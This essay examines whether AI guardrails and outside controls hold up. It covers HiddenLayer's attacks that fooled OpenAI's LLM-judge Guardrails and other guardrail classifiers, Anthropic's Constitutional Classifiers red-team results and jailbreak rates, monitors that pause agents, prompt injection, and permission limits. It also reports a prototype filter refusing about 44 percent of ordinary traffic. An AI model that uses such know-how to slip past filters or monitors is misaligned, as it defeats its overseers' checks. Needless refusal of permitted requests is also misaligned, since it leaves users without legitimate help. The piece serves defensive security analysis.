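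External controls can watch an agent's actions as well as its prompts, as HiddenLayer's product for coding agents does. OpenAI now runs a similar monitor on Astra that can pause a task when the model seems to exceed its instructions. Yet OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such monitoring as a second layer that "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. OpenAI is defending its own part of the work here, but the point holds for any deployer that has to give a model real power. For example, a hospital that uses an AI agent to read patient records has to give the agent access to them, even if it keeps the agent off the open internet.

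## Whether controls outside the model hold up better

Some of the best evidence against guardrails comes from two HiddenLayer posts, neither written by Bonner. In October 2025 OpenAI released Guardrails, a toolkit that deployers can use to screen a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, partly by having another language model judge them. Four days later, McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that an attacker could fool this judge along with the model it was protecting. That November, Schulz and Yeung (2025) showed in *EchoGram* that attackers could get several guardrail models to approve attacks or to flag harmless messages.

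Both findings support HiddenLayer's call for independent controls. If a deployer uses similar models to write answers and to check them, one weakness can disable both. McCauley and Schulz go further and argue that if a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a judge built on it must be vulnerable too. That is probably true, but an attack that works on one may not work on the other. In their test, the judge blocked HiddenLayer's April 2025 jailbreak until they adapted it. So the guardrail would have stopped someone who copied the jailbreak from the internet, which is about what Pearcy said of safety training.

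EchoGram is more awkward for HiddenLayer, because it also fooled an older version of the company's own classifier. Schulz and Yeung blame the training data. Guardrail makers often train their products on similar collections of attacks and harmless text, so the products can share blind spots, and an attacker can reuse one trick against several of them. Even if a shop buys its chatbot and its filter from different companies, an attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness in both.

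### What a second layer is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that safety training fails against 1 attack in 10 and a filter misses 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, the filter also misses 1 in 20 of the attacks that beat the training, so 1 in 200 gets through both. If instead every attack that the filter misses also beats the training, 1 in 20 gets through. The filter is still worth having in that case, since it halves the number of successful attacks, but ten times as many succeed as would with an independent filter that had the same miss rate.

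A buyer can learn more from how often the filter catches attacks that already work against their model than from the vendor's detection rate, which doesn't show which of these cases applies.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each try has a 1 in 200 chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent tries has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An even chance takes about 139 tries, or only 14 if the failures coincide. Real tries are not independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. But a deployer that uses detection and response may block the account long before the 139th try.

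A filter can also raise false alarms. Suppose the shop's filter is as accurate as the fraud detector in the earlier bank example, but attacks are ten times as common as fraud was there, at 1,000 in a million requests. The filter would still produce 9,990 false alerts and only 950 true ones. If the shop blocks every flagged request, it turns away 9,990 legitimate requests. If its staff spend two minutes reviewing each alert, they need more than 360 hours.

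### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of how well filters can work. Its system covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one filter to check the user's message and another to check the model's answer as it appeared, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

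Anthropic trained both filters from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't. The list allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model turned the list into thousands of training examples, including translated and disguised ones. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and retrain only the filters.

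In the first test, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten forbidden questions. But it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which is too much for a commercial product. A later version, which was not the system attacked in this test, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

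A public challenge in February 2025 went less well. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four people had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. But the rules helped the attackers. An automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough, feedback a real weapon-maker wouldn't get, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

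Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced some of the remaining failures to filters that checked questions and answers separately, which let an attacker make each look harmless on its own. They replaced the input filter with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer in the context of the question. This took more computing power, so they put a less demanding screen in front of it. In the final design, the screen is a probe, a very small classifier applied to the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate filter model, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

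The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
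|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Exchange classifier with a cheap screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe with a separate filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1 percent more computation. It also reports an 87 percent fall in wrongly refused requests, measured from the older figure of 0.38 percent. The fall is about a third when measured from the 0.073 percent in the table.

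The improvement in security is less certain than the savings. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three to four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there was about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The third row shows zero, but experts outside the reward programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

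A refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean about 500 refusals in a million requests, far fewer than the 9,990 false alarms in the illustrative example. But Anthropic's filters can avoid false alarms unusually easily, since hardly any honest customer asks about something that resembles a nerve agent. Prompt injection is harder to screen for because the malicious instruction can look like ordinary text. In 2025, safeguards raised the share of prompt injections that Claude Opus 4 withstood from 71 to 89 percent. Willison called letting one attack in ten through "really bad", and said that in application security even 99 percent is a failing grade.

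Cunningham and colleagues also provide rare evidence on whether two layers fail together. The probe's judgements overlapped less with an external filter's than two external filters' judgements did with each other, and combining the probe with a filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters. This supports the idea of layers, but it helps HiddenLayer's case less, because a probe needs the model's internal activity, which a customer renting the model usually can't see. HiddenLayer can offer such a customer a filter from a company with different commercial interests, but the filter will still fail on the same attacks if it reads the same text and learned from the same examples. An outside monitor is more likely to add protection if it looks at other evidence, such as the agent's tool calls.

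### The case that guardrails fail anyway

Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a series of public competitions in attacking language models, argued on Lenny's Podcast in December 2025 that guardrails do not work. He said anyone determined enough to trick a leading model will also get past the guardrail. He gave little weight to vendors' claims that they catch 99 percent of attacks, because so many attacks are possible that the remaining 1 percent is practically unlimited.

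*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers could beat most of the published defences it examined. Schulhoff co-wrote the paper, so it and the podcast shouldn't count as independent opinions.

Schulhoff is right about determined attackers, such as the winner of Anthropic's public challenge, but "do not work" is too strong. The one high-risk jailbreak of Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, and most people who want to misuse a chatbot will not spend that long. As with the growing difficulty of jailbreaks in general, how much this deters attackers depends on what they stand to gain. Someone trying to steal a hospital's patient records is much more likely to spend 30 hours than someone who wants a rude letter to a courier.

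### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A deployer can also plan for some attacks to succeed by limiting the damage they can do. David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group argued for this approach at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. Guardrails make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't limit the damage from those that do. He recommended tracking which text comes from untrusted sources and removing the model's access to sensitive functions while it handles that text. For example, the shoe shop's chatbot could lose the ability to open customers' orders while it reads product reviews.

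The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. It warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text with no dependable boundary between them. It advised designers to reduce the harm an injection can do, and to consider whether a language model is suitable if the remaining risk is too high.

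More recent research supports this pessimism. In June 2026 Willison described work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models distinguish their own text and their operator's instructions from a user's text. They found that models rely heavily on a passage's style to identify its source, even when the labels around it show that it came from somebody else. Changing the style of the attack text but not its meaning reduced the average success rate from 61 to 10 percent. If the models had relied on the labels, the change should have made little difference.

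The shop's limit on refunds is a control of the same kind, and ordinary software can enforce it. A hospital can't take patient records away from an agent whose job is to read them, but it can limit the agent to one patient at a time, so that a successful attack exposes one record instead of 200,000.

An agent that must ask for approval before every action saves little work, and staff who approve fifty requests a day will soon stop reading them. But these limits are the strongest available control for a deployer that worries more about what an agent might do than about what it might write.

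### What red teaming can establish

HiddenLayer also recommends regular red teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives an upper limit on the effort needed to exploit it. Red teaming can also expose faults that testing a filter alone would not reveal. During Anthropic's first reward programme, one participant appeared to have a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues found that the filter had worked. A software error had let the system keep sending text for a short time after the filter flagged it.

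A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Suppose a red team tries 300 attacks on the shop's chatbot, chosen at random from a large collection, and none succeeds. The shop can then be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks in that collection would work. But it has learned almost nothing about attacks outside the collection, or about a patient person who reads the chatbot's replies and adapts. For example, paid testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's system with the low-compute screen, but attackers with more expertise later found one.

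Schulhoff instead complains that automated red teaming works too well. Every current model has weaknesses, so a vendor's tool will always find some, and the frightened customer may then buy the vendor's guardrail. HiddenLayer sells both red teaming tools and guardrails. A report that somebody can trick the chatbot is therefore of little use by itself. A tester would learn more by assuming that the attacker controls what the chatbot writes, and checking whether that is enough to issue a refund or reach another customer's address. The shop should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model or connects a new tool.

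### Who should supply the controls

Anthropic tells its critics that it already supplies several layers. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others", a spokeswoman said in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article that The Star reprinted in May 2026. Her claim relies on the same assumption of independence as the illustrative example, and how true it is depends on the layers. The results for the probe support it, while HiddenLayer's attack on OpenAI's Guardrails shows how it can fail. Anthropic also monitors accounts over time, which is how it discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Such monitoring can catch an attacker whose jailbreak works perfectly, but possibly only after some of the harm is done.

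Developers also have to serve all their users at once. The Star reports that the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a loophole that let users direct Claude to attack a computer network. Weeks later the loophole was still open, and closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own defences. The US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5 that June led to a similar argument. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the government's report on the jailbreak, said the model had been repairing insecure code, which is what defenders need it to do.

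A deployer can settle such questions more easily than a developer can. No hospital needs its records agent to probe other people's networks, so a hospital can forbid it outright. This is a better argument for controls chosen by the deployer than the claim that developers' controls are useless.

Anthropic itself has found its filters inadequate. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage. The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Ortutay (2026) also reports in *Anthropic delays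 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The pause supports both sides of the dispute. Anthropic considers external controls important enough to hold back products for them, which is close to what HiddenLayer has argued since 2022. But the pause also shows that filters good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's account of what the standard is, although Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license.

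In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave deployers advice that sounds much like HiddenLayer's. He warned them not to simply rely on assurances from model makers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). He suggested treating a model as a possible insider risk, like an employee with powerful access who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that his seven rules include an emergency brake.

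Nadella has a commercial stake in this question because Microsoft sells security software and its venture fund has invested in HiddenLayer. But his reasoning supports limiting a model's permissions more than it supports adding another AI monitor. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he encourages companies to use models to check one another but warns that this can leave companies with "nested black boxes". He therefore wants controls outside the model to limit what it can access and do.

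All of this advice is about protecting the organisation that follows it. A hospital's monitor can protect its patients from a hijacked agent, but it can't stop a stranger from using a different model to plan an attack on the hospital. Protecting the public depends on whoever runs the model that the attacker uses. If a developer such as Anthropic runs it, the developer's filters apply to every user, including the attacker, but someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it themselves and can leave the filters out.
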